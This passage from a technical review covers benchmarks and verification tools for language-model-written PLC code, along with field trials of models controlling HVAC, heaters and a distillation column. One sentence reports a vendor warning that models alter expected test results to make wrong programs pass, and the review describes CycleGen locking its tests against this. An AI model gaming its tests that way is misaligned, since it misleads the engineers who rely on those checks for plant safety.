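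GPT-5.5 did best, but it also had the widest gap between programs that compiled and programs that passed. Nearly four-fifths of its failed programs compiled, compared with about a quarter of Qwen3-Coder-Next's. When a model is better at writing the language, a larger share of its mistakes are ones a compiler can't catch.

Sending the compiler's error messages back to the model, as in the CODESYS loop, doesn't solve this. Chen and colleagues tested a simplified LLM4PLC that plans the program first and then repairs compilation errors, but leaves out the original's formal verification. It raised the share of programs that compiled from 84.93% to 90.53%, but the share that passed fell slightly, from 74.63% to 74.42%. This result applies only to planning and compiler feedback. In their version of AutoPLC, only 62.92% of programs passed, but it used a different compiler and a substitute for the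 original's private knowledge base.

Longer programs are much harder for the models. Of the direct attempts, 87.17% passed when the reference program had at most 20 lines, compared with 48.61% when it had more than 80. Among the programs that compiled, 4% were wrong in the shortest group and a third were wrong in the longest. The longest group has only 27 tasks, but all eight models did worse on it than on the shortest. The longest reference program has 170 lines, whereas Siemens advertises that Eigen can generate a complete project.

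Chen and colleagues also classified the failures of five models. In just over half of the 146 programs that didn't compile, the first reported error was a malformed statement or declaration. Another 157 programs compiled and ran but produced wrong outputs. The table sorts these 157 by type of failure and gives an invented example of each type from the pumping station.

| Type of fault | Programs | What it might look like at the pumping station |
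|---|---|---|
| Updating outputs | 43 | The "pump running" light shows the previous scan's state |
| Arithmetic and limits | 35 | Pump 1 starts at 2.5 metres instead of 2.0 |
| Timing and call order | 25 | The timer runs before the program has read the probe |
| Reset and priority | 15 | The level rule overrides the cutoff |
| Stored state | 14 | The pump stops as soon as the level rises above 2.0 metres |
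| Detecting a change | 13 | One long press of a button counts as many presses |
| Starting values | 9 | Both pumps start when the controller powers up |
| Numerical precision | 3 | A calculated level differs in the last decimal place |

A second person independently classified 40 of the programs and agreed on 33. Most disagreements were about whether a fault belonged in output updates, the broadest class, or in a more specific one.

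### Faults that disappear after a few scans

The shift register that GPT-4o got wrong ended with the right outputs, so a test of the final state would have passed it. The four bits are `Q0` to `Q3`, and `D0` is the new value to move in. A correct program assigns them from the end:

```
Q3 := Q2;  Q2 := Q1;  Q1 := Q0;  Q0 := D0;
```

GPT-4o's program in effect did the opposite:

```
Q0 := D0;  Q1 := Q0;  Q2 := Q1;  Q3 := Q2;
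```

| Scan | What happens | Correct bits | GPT-4o's bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | A set signal turns every bit on | 1111 | 1111 |
| 12 | The register shifts in a 0 | 0111 | 0000 |
| 13 | Nothing; the bits hold | 0111 | 0000 |
| 14 | A reset clears every bit | 0000 | 0000 |

In scan 12, GPT-4o's program overwrites `Q0` before copying it, so the new 0 spreads to all four bits.

A tester who checks every fifth scan will catch this only if a check falls on scan 12 or 13, so the tester will miss it from three of the five possible starting points. Chen and colleagues tried this on all 157 programs with wrong outputs. The pass rates below are for direct requests to the five models.

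| Scans checked | Wrong programs missed | Apparent pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every scan | 0 | 79.53 |
| Every second scan | 11 | 80.27 |
| Every fifth scan | 34 | 81.79 |
| Every tenth scan | 47 | 82.66 |
| Last scan only | 98 | 86.05 |

The middle three rows also include the first and last scans of each scenario. Checking every fifth scan from other starting points missed between 19 and 44 programs. Misses are common because 144 of the 157 programs returned to the correct outputs at some point after going wrong.

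Some short faults would not matter in a plant. Another of the 157 programs switches on a light one scan late because it calls a timer before giving it the current sensor reading, and nobody would notice a delay of a few milliseconds. CycleBench still counts this as a failure, so its failure rate does not measure how often models write dangerous code.

### CycleGen and SemaPLC

Chen and colleagues also tried to improve the results with a method called CycleGen, which works without access to the reference programs:

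1. The model reads the requirement and writes a set of tests, with input values and the expected outputs after each scan.
2. In a separate session that doesn't include the tests, the same model writes five complete programs.
3. If a program doesn't compile, the model gets the compiler's messages and one chance to repair it.
4. CycleGen runs the tests on the programs that compile, and picks the one with the best results.

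This procedure raised the average pass rate across the eight models from 74.63% to 83.31%. Most of the gain came from making five attempts and taking the first one that compiled, which alone gave 79.94%. Adding repairs raised the rate to 81.69%, and the tests added the rest. The whole procedure used about nine times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) per task as a direct request. Going from five attempts to eight used more tokens and didn't help. Weaker models gained the most. GPT-4o's pass rate rose by ten percentage points, but GPT-5.5's rose by only two.

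CycleGen locks the tests before the model writes any code, so the model can't change an expected result to suit a wrong program. CODESYS warns that models do this. But the tests may be wrong from the start. In a trial on 24 tasks, Chen and colleagues ran 138 sets of tests on the reference programs. The reference programs fully passed only 75 of the sets, so the other 63 would have marked down a correct program.

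Better tests would also have limited value. CycleGen still failed in 402 of 2,408 attempts, and in 327 of those failures the researchers found that none of the five programs was correct. They developed the method on the same 301 tasks, so it may do worse on new ones.

For comparison, they partly rebuilt SemaPLC, an agent that checks its own code before delivering it, and ran it with GPT-4o only. It passed 31.89% of the tasks without repairs and 45.85% when they allowed one or two repairs after each check. GPT-4o passed 72.76% when they asked it directly for the program. Any run that didn't satisfy SemaPLC's checks ended at a limit on repairs, calls, tokens, cost or time, so the low rates are weak evidence about the original system. Its checker's decisions are more informative. It approved 75 programs, of which 69 were correct, but rejected 42 other correct ones. If a plant used a checker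 like this, few faulty programs would get through, but engineers would have to recheck many good ones.

### Programs that run a simulated plant

CycleBench gives each program a fixed list of inputs. If the benchmark included the pumping station, the water level would follow the list whether or not the pumps were running. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also simulates the equipment, so each output affects what the sensors read in the next scan.

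PLCWorld has 473 versions of its 100 tasks, with different equipment response times, starting positions and outside requests. These variations can expose programs that wrongly rely on fixed timing. For example, a program might tell a gripper to close, wait for a fixed time and then tell a lift to rise. If the gripper closes more slowly than usual, the lift leaves the part behind, even though the commands came in the right order. A correct program waits for the sensor that confirms the grip before raising the lift.

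The tasks have three levels of difficulty. Easy tasks need a single function, such as stopping a trolley. Medium tasks combine several functions in one job, and hard tasks involve separate jobs that share equipment. GPT-5.5 completed 83.96% of the easy cases and 84.09% of the medium ones, but only 24.51% of the hard ones. Claude Sonnet 5 completed none of the hard cases in motion control and about 4% of those in material handling. The researchers' reference programs succeeded in all 473 cases, so the hard tasks are possible.

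Kim and colleagues score safety separately because a program can complete its task and still break a safety rule, such as by moving a machine when an interlock forbids it. On the hard motion tasks, GPT-5.5's programs broke at least one safety rule in 65% of runs. Adapted versions of four published methods, including AutoPLC and SemaPLC, did not consistently improve the results.

In one case, a program passed every check that its own workflow had generated and then got stuck. It waited to release a part until the receiver confirmed having it, but the receiver could only confirm this after the release. The checks contained the same mistake. CycleGen could have the same problem, since one model writes both the tests and the code.

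PLCWorld doesn't simulate contact forces or bending, and Kim and colleagues haven't compared its simulated machines with measurements from real ones. In the direct tests, each language model had to write its program without running or correcting it. An agent with access to a simulator might do better.

### Small tasks, fallible references and older models

All these pass rates come from small samples of PLC work. Zhang and de Sousa list ten earlier collections of PLC tasks. Six had about 100 tasks or fewer, and one had three. *Agentic AI Architecture Concepts for the Engineering of Automation Systems* compares seven ways of organising agents on only two laboratory examples. Most CycleBench tasks require a single block with a few inputs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test complicated interlocks or large systems. Engineers often have to change one part of an old project without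 disturbing the rest, and a good score on isolated blocks is weak evidence that a model can do that.

The reference programs may also be wrong. For some CycleBench tasks, language models helped to draft the requirement from the reference code, and two PLC engineers then reviewed the requirement and code together. If the engineers overlooked a fault in the code, the requirement might describe it as intended behaviour, or a correct program might fail because it lacks the fault. Much of the code is public, so some models may have been trained on the answers, which would inflate their scores.

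A pass rate from one benchmark doesn't carry over to another. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, most of them small, on 18 specialised languages. On the 31 Structured Text tasks, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, passed 38.7%, about half the average in CycleBench. The models, tasks and checks all differ, so both figures could be correct, but an engineer can't use either to predict the error rate in a particular plant.

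None of these benchmarks tested the strongest models available in December 2026. The newest models they included were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scores on the hard tasks may already be out of date, because PLCWorld gives some reason to expect rapid improvement. GPT-4o completed only about 9% of its easy cases, while GPT-5.5 completed 84%. CycleBench found no similar improvement in faults that compilers miss. GPT-5.5 passed many more tasks than GPT-4o, but a slightly higher share of its programs compiled and then failed (12.29% against 11.63%).

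## Formal verification and runtime checks of model-written code

CycleBench runs each program on a fixed list of inputs, so a program can pass and still fail on a sequence outside that list. Formal verification covers every sequence the program could receive. An engineer writes down a property that the program must satisfy, and a tool called a model checker tries to prove it or to find inputs that break it. Since 2024, researchers have connected model checkers and PLC runtimes to language models, so that when a check fails, the language model has to repair its code. The result depends on the properties being right, and in one benchmark, engineers had to revise 53 of the 117 tasks.

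### One property of the pumping station

At the pumping station, no pump should run while the high-level cutoff is active. The cutoff is active when `HighTimer.Q` is true, so an engineer can write the rule as a formula:

```
G ( HighTimer.Q → (NOT Pump1 AND NOT Pump2) )
```

The arrow means that if the left side is true, the right side must also be true, and `G` means that this holds at the end of every scan.

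The program must also be in a form the checker can analyze. *ESBMC-PLC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) translates each program into an endless loop where each pass is one scan. At the start of a pass, every input takes an arbitrary value of its type. The program's statements then run in order, and the pass ends with a test of the property. Stored values such as timers carry over to the next pass.

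Bounded model checking searches for a fault by writing out the first few scans as one large set of equations and adding the condition that the property fails. A program called a solver then looks for values that satisfy both the equations and the condition. If it finds some, they form a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that leads to the fault. If none exist, the property holds for that number of scans.

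Suppose a language model has put the two cutoff lines at the top:

```
HighTimer(IN := HighProbe, PT := T#2s);
IF HighTimer.Q THEN Pump1 := FALSE; Pump2 := FALSE; END_IF;
IF Level < 2.0 THEN Pump1 := TRUE; END_IF;
IF Level < 1.5 THEN Pump2 := TRUE; END_IF;
IF Level > StopLevel THEN Pump1 := FALSE; Pump2 := FALSE; END_IF;
```

With `StopLevel` at 3.0 metres, and with scans of one second to keep the example short, the checker would return something like this:

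| Scan | `Level` | `HighProbe` | `HighTimer.Q` | `Pump1` after the cutoff lines | `Pump1` at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | TRUE | FALSE | FALSE | TRUE |
| 2 | 1.8 | TRUE | FALSE | TRUE | TRUE |
| 3 | 1.8 | TRUE | TRUE | FALSE | TRUE |

In scan 3 the level rule overrides the cutoff. A person writing tests might never combine a level of 1.8 metres with a wet probe at 3.4 metres, because the readings contradict each other, but a stuck level sensor can produce this combination. The checker tries it because it has no information about the tank.

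Bounded checking finds this fault, but it can't prove that the correct program is safe forever, because a PLC never stops scanning. The checker can use induction to prove that. It checks the first scans from the real starting values, then checks a scan that starts from any stored values. If the property holds in both checks, it holds for any number of scans. The original program passes because its last line switches both pumps off whenever `HighTimer.Q` is true, whatever the earlier scans did.

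### LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC

*LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to give a language model feedback from a model checker. The language model plans a program, writes it in Structured Text and corrects it until it compiles. It receives only one compiler error at a time, since one missing semicolon can cause several. The model checker, nuXmv, then checks whether the program meets its requirements, and any failure goes back to the language model.

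The pipeline reportedly raised the success rate, meaning the share of 40 test files that compiled, from 47% to 72%. This measure doesn't show how often the programs met their requirements. Checked code also ran on physical equipment, the warehouse module of a miniature factory.

Another flaw in LLM4PLC was that the language model wrote the Structured Text separately from the system description that nuXmv checked, so the two could differ. If the description had the pumping station's cutoff in the right place but the code did not, nuXmv would not detect the error. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) object in *Agents4PLC* that this verifies the design but not the code.

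Their own system passes the code to PLCverif, a tool that automatically translates Structured Text for a model checker. Separate agents look up documentation, plan, write, debug and check the code. With GPT-4o, all 23 test programs compiled, but only 8 of the 16 easy ones and 2 of the 7 medium ones passed verification. ChatDev, a general-purpose coding system running on the same model, had 7 easy and 2 medium programs pass, although it sometimes wrote in Python or C++. With so few tasks, a difference of one program is no evidence that the specialised agents helped.

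### SemaPLC

The newest of these systems checks code mainly by running it. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaPLC*, describe an agent, built at the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA, that works inside an existing PLC project. It looks up the project's signal names and the inputs of its function blocks, and edits only the part it has to write. Each version of the code then goes through three checks:

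1. The model reviews its code against a checklist that the developers wrote. The list asks, for example, whether something sets every output and which command wins when two compete.
2. A compiler builds the code together with the rest of the project.
3. The agent loads a test copy into a PLC runtime, which executes it scan by scan. It forces the inputs to chosen values and compares the outputs with what the requirement calls for.

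SemaPLC does not let the model declare its own work finished. It compares every reported pass with the log of the tool that ran the check, and any edit cancels all earlier passes. The model gets two repair attempts for each check. If a check still fails after that, SemaPLC reports the task as incomplete.

Chen and colleagues partly rebuilt this system for CycleBench and got poor results. Tu and colleagues report much better results for the original system on two sets of tasks. The first set has 117 tasks from a later version of the Agents4PLC benchmark. They ran PLCverif on the finished programs and counted a program as passing if it satisfied at least 80% of its properties. Each task has about five properties, so a program could pass while violating one, even if that property was the equivalent of the pumping station's cutoff rule.

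The second set has 65 tasks, each covering a section of one of ten industrial plants. The new code has to build and run inside a supplied project. The runtime score, from 0 to 100, measures how many of the code's outputs match those of a hidden reference program in up to six scenarios. Code that doesn't build scores zero. The table gives averages over seven language models, with GPT-5.5 alone in the last column.

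| Method | Passed formal check, 117 tasks (%) | Compiled, 65 tasks (%) | Runtime score, 65 tasks | Runtime score, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | 30.2 | 58.7 | 22.4 | 54.5 |
| AutoPLC | 62.4 | 81.5 | 31.4 | 61.1 |
| Agents4PLC | 63.9 | 71.2 | 30.3 | 63.6 |
| SemaPLC | 72.6 | 89.4 | 52.2 | 65.4 |

SemaPLC's average lead of more than 20 points on runtime behaviour comes mostly from results with weaker models. With GPT-5.5 it leads Agents4PLC by less than two points, and Tu and colleagues didn't repeat their runs to see how much the scores vary.

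Running the code seems to help with faults that a compiler can't catch. In a test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the weaker models, adding the runtime check raised the runtime score from 43.7 to 54.1, while the share of programs that compiled rose by only 1.5 points. The check also increased token use by about 75%.

One task, for example, involves a section of a coking refinery and requires a value of 500 when flow is low and 2,500 when the flow transmitter fails, with the failure taking priority. Agents4PLC's program compiled, but when both conditions held, a later line overwrote 2,500 with 500, the same kind of mistake as the pumping station's misplaced cutoff. SemaPLC's first working version used 2,500 for low flow as well as for transmitter failure. When the agent forced low flow, it saw 2,500 instead of 500, corrected the code and ran the checks again.

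With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 24% of the outputs in the final test were present but still wrong, mostly when a scenario pushed an input past its limits. The score also leaves out any output whose name suggests an alarm or a fault, so a program could score well without a working alarm.

Before the formal test, PLC engineers audited the 117 tasks in three rounds and found faults in the properties of 43. After a further review, the team had revised 53 tasks in all, and the repaired benchmark has 607 properties. Some of the original task descriptions were too vague. Some properties contained wrong constants or contradicted each other, so a correct program could fail them, while others were true of any program, so a faulty program could pass them. Scores on the unrepaired benchmark are therefore unreliable.

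KUKA has built SemaPLC into iiQWorks, its engineering software. PLC development time reportedly fell by an average of 45% in internal projects, but this figure, like the vendors' speed claims, doesn't measure faults.

### Checking ladder diagrams

Agents4PLC and SemaPLC write Structured Text, but many safety interlocks are written as ladder diagrams. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) reports that PLCverif can't read ladder diagrams without manual work. The files that open-source editors export are also awkward to translate because they record shapes, positions and wires but not the order of execution. A checker has to infer the order from the drawing, and a mistake could move the pumping station's cutoff from the end of the program to the start.

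ESBMC-PLC reads ladder diagrams directly. On a benchmark of 241 programs, it proved 127 safe by induction and found violations in 90. It rejected 17, and in the other 7 its proof ignored an arithmetic overflow. Dantas and colleagues count no wrong verdicts, although they corrected one expected answer after an earlier run and wrote 217 of the programs themselves. As a more independent check, they ran PLCverif on converted versions of 207 of the programs, and its verdicts matched ESBMC-PLC's every time.

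An earlier version of the tool was less reliable. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *K-ESBMC*, built a separate program that executes ladder diagrams according to the IEC standard, and compared its results with the checker's on 13 programs. The results differed on three, and the checker was wrong each time because it mishandled timers. In one case it reported that two green traffic lights could be on together, although the program's timers made this impossible.

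The opposite error, a missed violation, is more dangerous. In one case, a program kept a stairwell light on for a while after someone passed the motion sensor, but the property required the sensor or a button to be active whenever the light was on. The checker missed this violation because it skipped the timer. Here the property was wrong, since such a light is meant to stay on after the person passes. But a checker that skipped `HighTimer` would also pass the pumping station program with its cutoff in the wrong place, because the cutoff would never become active during the check.

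The current version of ESBMC-PLC is designed to reject programs it can't translate, which limits its use. It accepted 115 (28%) of 413 ladder programs from public GitHub projects. Dantas and colleagues could compare 104 of these with the code that MATIEC, an open-source PLC compiler, generated from the same file, and they found no differences. But the programs were small, with a median of six contacts, coils and blocks. ESBMC-PLC would reject a ladder version of the pumping station because it doesn't accept a comparison such as `Level < 2.0` as a condition on a rung.

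### Recovering a program from its records

Source code is often missing in plants that are decades old, and an engineer can't check a program without it. The plant's database of past readings may still hold the controller's inputs and outputs. Chang and Khan (2026), in *Trace2ST*, asked Claude to write a program that would reproduce such records. Claude received a summary of the recording and wrote a program. A simulator then ran the program on the recorded inputs and returned any mismatches with the recorded outputs, up to three times.

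Chang and Khan tried this on 47 programs, using a generated recording of 4,000 scans for each. Claude's versions reproduced 43 of the recordings exactly. On new random inputs, their outputs matched the original program's in 94% of scans on average. Matching a recording was much easier than recovering the program, though. When Chang and Khan designed inputs to trigger rare behaviour, such as a reset after a fault, only 12 of the 47 versions matched the original throughout. One that didn't, a pulse generator, had reproduced its recording exactly but matched the original in 13% of scans on these inputs.

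Most errors were in parts of the program that the recording had never exercised. For 31 of the programs, Chang and Khan gave the model a second recording that targeted rare behaviour. Average agreement on new inputs that also targeted rare behaviour rose from 80% to 98%.

A working plant can't always supply that second recording. If the pumping station's level sensor had never failed, years of data would include no scan in which the cutoff acted. A recovered program could omit the cutoff and still match every reading. An engineer who used it to replace an old controller would remove the protection without seeing any difference in the test.

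### Incomplete properties

A correct proof can also miss a fault because nobody wrote the property that would reveal it. The pumping station's cutoff rule doesn't require the pumps ever to run, so a program that keeps both off forever satisfies it. A program whose timer waits 60 seconds instead of two, as the Taum Sauk program's did after an edit, also satisfies the rule. In Liu and colleagues' worked example, a light should be on when one button is pressed and another is not. A program that leaves the light on permanently would also satisfy the property they show.

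Dantas and colleagues measured how much a set of properties can miss. They made 60 altered versions of two benchmark programs, each with one small change, such as a reversed contact or a missing interlock condition. Of the 40 versions whose behaviour changed, the properties supplied with the benchmark caught only 11 (27%). The researchers repeated the test on small programs, using properties they had written to observe each construct, and caught 32 of 73 (44%). They meant the changes to imitate translation errors, but a language model could make the same mistakes when writing a program.

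A property can also hold only because its condition never occurs. For example, if the cutoff can never become active, it is trivially true that no pump runs while the cutoff is active. ESBMC-PLC checks whether the condition can occur, and found 2 such cases among 207 properties. It might still miss the misspelt signal at Taum Sauk, because it treats a variable that the program reads but never sets as an input, so it could treat the misspelt name as a working probe.

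Language models can help write the formal properties that code is checked against, but their mistakes are hard to spot. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn written requirements for nine aerospace control systems into such properties. Verification accuracy was 46.5%, about the same as with a NASA toolchain that needs more manual work, and the models sometimes misread the requirements. Newer models would probably do better, but a person still has to compare each property with what the plant needs.

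In an industrial study, *A Verification-Aware Pipeline for Programmable Logic Controllers*, Salari, Enoiu and colleagues checked 13 program units from an electropneumatic brake control system. A language model drafted the surrounding code, and the researchers wrote the final requirements by hand. All 13 units passed, though for one the researchers checked an abstract version of its requirements instead of its actual logic.

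### Code and checks that share a misreading

When the user supplies no properties, Agents4PLC asks a language model to write them. In SemaPLC, the agent that writes the code also derives the expected test results. If the model misunderstands the requirement, it can make the same mistake in both the code and the checks, as happened in one PLCWorld case. Tu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they scored SemaPLC with separate tests.

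The probe's wiring at the pumping station could cause such a mistake. Engineers often wire such a probe to give TRUE while dry, so that a broken wire reads FALSE, as high water does, and stops the pumps. A model that assumed TRUE meant wet would write a cutoff that works backwards. It would then write a property with the same assumption, and the checker would prove that the code satisfies it. More proofs from the same model wouldn't reveal the error, so somebody has to look at the wiring diagram or wet the probe and check its signal.

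The tools can have this problem too, since researchers now write them with language models. Chang and Khan used Claude both to recover the programs and to develop the simulator for evaluating them. They therefore compared the simulator with two PLC runtimes that other people had written. They found and corrected five errors in how the simulator executed programs and one in how it handled the size of numbers.

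### Vendor dialects and timers

The same code can behave differently on two makes of controller, so a proof about its behavior on one may not hold on the other. An ordinary on-delay timer, like the one in the pumping station, restarts from zero whenever its input turns off. Salari and colleagues found that some vendors' libraries and older systems use timers that keep the accumulated time. Waves that wet the probe for half a second at a time would trip the cutoff at the fourth wave with such a timer, but would never trip it with an ordinary one.

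When Chang and Khan compared their simulator with MATIEC, 9 of 144 tests gave different outputs. MATIEC converts a duration to a number in seconds, while the simulator used milliseconds. The IEC standard leaves the choice of unit to the vendor.

Timers are also hard for the checkers. Tu and colleagues examined a larger pool of SemaPLC's programs, 32 of which used an on-delay timer. Their version of PLCverif couldn't decide any of the 174 properties of those programs, so it might not have been able to decide the pumping station's cutoff rule either. This looks like a limit of their set-up, because PLCverif settled all ten timer programs in Dantas and colleagues' comparison, which ran it with a different model checker.

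Proving how long something takes is harder than proving that two things never happen together. At 10 milliseconds per scan, the fault in the pumping station example first appears in scan 201, so a bounded search must cover at least 201 scans. ESBMC-PLC took 32 seconds to show that no run of 201 scans broke a two-second deadline when every scan lasted exactly 10 milliseconds. When scans could last anywhere from 10 to 30 milliseconds, it covered only 9 scans within the five-minute limit. With extra facts about the timer, induction proved similar deadlines in under 0.2 seconds, but only for a single timer.

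These proofs also assume that scans stay within the stated range. Dantas and colleagues tested one program that was proved to respond within 50 milliseconds, running it in a task that should have run every 10 milliseconds. When they let one scan take 40 milliseconds, the response took 80. Salari and colleagues modelled a timer only as expired or not expired, so their proofs for the brake system don't cover the length of any delay.

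### The tank and the running controller

The property for the pumping station concerns two program variables, `Pump1` and `Pump2`. If the contacts of a pump's relay weld together, the motor keeps running after the PLC has switched it off, and the tank can overflow even though the proof is correct. No check of the code could have found the misplaced probes at Taum Sauk either. To prove that the tank never overflows, an engineer would need equations for the inflow, the outflow and the pumps, and evidence that these equations match the real station.

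Leaving out the physical process can also produce false alarms. Because the inputs can take any value, the checker may report a fault that could occur only if the tank filled in a single scan. The engineer can exclude it by adding an assumption, such as a limit on how fast the level changes. But an assumption that the level and the probe always agree would also exclude the case of the stuck sensor.

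Controllers run a compiled version of the source code that engineers check. SemaPLC ensures that the source it delivers is byte-for-byte identical to the source in its last successful build. This prevents a late edit from being delivered without a successful build, but the plant may compile the program with another vendor's software. Tu and colleagues write that different vendor tools and scan timing require new checks. Dantas and colleagues compare their translation with MATIEC's code, so they would miss an error common to both. They say a comparison with a commercial controller would be useful next.

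A bounded search normally starts from the program's initial values, but after an online change, the new program starts with values the old one left behind. The search may never have covered that combination of values. A proof that covers any stored starting values, like the one for the pumping station's cutoff, doesn't have this weakness.

### Faults that a proof rules out

Despite these gaps, a proof can exclude faults that people regularly miss. The stairwell light controller that ships as an example with a commercial PLC board has such a fault. Pressing a button should toggle the light. The first part of the rung sets a stored value to TRUE, but the next part reads that new value as a sign that the light is already on and sets it back to FALSE in the same scan. The button can therefore never turn the light on, and Dantas and colleagues note that nothing in the drawing shows this. ESBMC-PLC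 warned that both instructions could act in one scan, and its counterexample showed the value still at FALSE after both buttons had been pressed.

Like its author, a reviewer can overlook such a fault because each line makes sense by itself. A model checker examines the combined effect of all the lines for every input its model allows. It can also expose malicious code that stays dormant during commissioning tests, but Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) found in *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs Using ESBMC-PLC+* that detection fell to 49% on a set that included more complicated arithmetic.

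Proof works best for interlocks, which are rules such as "the two valves are never open together" or "no pump runs during a cutoff". These rules are short, they often hold or fail within a single scan, and an engineer can take them from the plant's safety requirements without looking at the code. If a person writes the property to be proved before the model starts, a misreading by the model can't affect it. ESBMC-PLC's median run on its small benchmark programs took 0.03 seconds of processor time, so an engineer could also repeat the check after every edit, including minor ones that nobody would think to retest.

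## Trials in which models command running equipment

Engineers can test or verify a program before they download it, but a model that chooses setpoints or actions while a process runs keeps making new decisions that nobody has tested in advance. Researchers have mostly tried this in simulators. At least five published trials used real equipment. One was in an office in Yokohama, one used two small laboratory heaters, and one was at a particle accelerator. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) cites the other two, one on a factory floor and one in which a model operated real machines by calling their functions. None of the five was at a chemical plant or on a power grid. In the office, people entered every setting by hand, and at the accelerator an operator had to approve every change.

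The earliest work was more modest. In 2023, Song and colleagues had GPT-4 control the heating and cooling of a simulated building. *Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 did about as well as reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. It did worse than model predictive control (MPC), which uses a mathematical model of the process to predict the effects of possible actions and choose the best. Xia and colleagues then had agents plan and run tasks on a modular production line, whose stations engineers can rearrange, but Köhle and colleagues note that Xia's team evaluated only single steps.

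The evidence from buildings is the best surveyed. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies published up to March 2026, 15 of them mainly about control. Twelve of those 15 used only a simulator, one used past data from a commercial building, and the other two both describe the Yokohama office. One paper on a hospital's chillers is presented as a field study, but its methods section describes a simulator.

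### An office in Yokohama

For roughly six weeks one winter, Sawada and colleagues compared ordinary operation of an office's heating and cooling units with settings from GPT-4. The office covers 322 square metres and has seven units, and about 19 people worked there on an average day. Every two hours, the model chose either a temperature between 18 and 26 °C or "off" for each unit. It received the indoor and outdoor temperatures, the sunlight, an estimate of each unit's power use, the results of its earlier choices, and the workers' ratings from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). The researchers ran each request ten times and used the most common answer. People then checked the settings and entered them.

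On days when GPT-4 controlled the units, they used 47.92% less electricity than on days when they ran at a fixed 23 °C, and the workers' comfort ratings improved by 26%. In a second version, GPT-4 also received another model's description of a map of the room's temperatures and occupants. This version saved only 35%, perhaps partly because the description included where people were. Without it, GPT-4 could switch off a unit with people nearby because none of them had sent a rating.

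The fixed 23 °C was an easy baseline to beat. The outdoor temperature averaged 8 °C, so the units were mostly heating, and in the published examples GPT-4 set them to 19 or 20 °C or turned them off. An office manager who turned the thermostat down to 20 °C would also have saved electricity. Sawada and colleagues adjusted their results for the weather and the number of people, but these adjustments don't separate the model's skill from the effect of a cooler setting.

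The model's answers also varied a lot. In a preliminary test, GPT-4 had to cool four imaginary rooms to 22 °C. On a scale of 0 to 100, it opened the cooling valve to 30 in a room at 19 °C, which was already too cold, and to 20 in a room at 23 °C. When the researchers repeated the request, only about 30% of the attempts ranked the rooms consistently. In the office, its answers to the same request differed by around 2 °C.

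Newer models chose temperatures more consistently when Sawada and colleagues asked them to justify each choice from the sensor data. With that instruction, more than 90% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's single answers fell within half a degree of the average of ten answers given without it. The researchers call this accuracy, but it measures only consistency, so a model that always chose the same wrong temperature would score just as well.

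### How long a decision takes

The heater trial in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) gave GPT-3.5 more direct control. The model set the power of two small heaters, one with a fan blowing on it, and had to hold their average temperature at a target. For comparison, a PID controller, the usual kind in chemical plants, did the same job. It adjusts its output according to the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. GPT-3.5's average error was 35% larger than the PID controller's.

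One reason was delay. GPT-3.5 took an average of 34 seconds per decision over 53 decisions, and 73 seconds at worst, including time for checks and corrections. The heaters stayed at their previous power during that time, so the temperatures drifted from the values used for its decision. The mismatch led to more corrections, which took more time.

The model also made mistakes in physics. In one case it gave both heaters equal power without accounting for one already being hotter, and that one overheated. A model's temperature forecast was 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds, compared with the correct equations. The researchers moved most of their tests to a simulated copy that paused until the model responded. Even in the simulation, GPT-3.5's error was nearly three times that of the PID controller, and GPT-4o did worse than GPT-3.5.

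How much a delay matters depends on the equipment. Suppose a heater is warming a room steadily from 18 to 21 °C over an hour. If a model takes ten seconds to answer, the room warms by 3 × 10/3600, or less than 0.01 degrees, in that time. If the model takes 73 seconds, the room still warms by only 0.06 degrees. With either delay, the model could easily choose the room's temperature every ten minutes.

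Now suppose the pressure in a vessel is 5 bar when a fault sends it towards 8 bar, and the equipment must not exceed 7. If the pressure covers 63% of the remaining distance every half second, its value after *t* seconds is:

```
P(t) = 8 − 3 × e^(−t / 0.5)
```

The pressure reaches the 7 bar limit after 0.55 seconds. By then, a PLC with a 10-millisecond scan has run its program more than 50 times and can open a relief valve. The model's answer arrives more than nine seconds after the pressure passes the limit, and even a one-second response would be too late. The model could still choose the target pressure, such as a lower one overnight, and leave a PID loop in the PLC to hold it.

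Neubauer and colleagues similarly distinguish slower decisions from fast control loops. One chiller-control system in their review needs about two seconds per decision, which is fast enough to choose which chillers should run but too slow to control fast loops. A system with an acceptable average response time can also still have delays long enough to cause problems. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026), which tests small models on controlling the temperature of a single zone, lists measuring the slowest responses and testing the system with physical hardware as remaining work.

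### A simulated distillation column

A distillation column boils a liquid mixture so that the lighter component leaves at the top and the heavier one at the bottom. Changing the purity at one end affects the purity at the other, which makes the column hard to control. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) let DeepSeek-V4-Flash choose the two purity targets every five minutes in a simulator, while model predictive control (MPC) adjusted the flows to reach them. Rosenthal compared this with MPC using fixed targets under 16 operating conditions, with ten one-hour runs of the language model in each.

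The language model reduced error when the column started far from its targets, but increased it when the column started on target and the feed changed. In the first case, the 95th percentile of accumulated error was 59 with the model and 162 with MPC alone. In the second, the error was 3.90 with the model and 0.38 with MPC alone.

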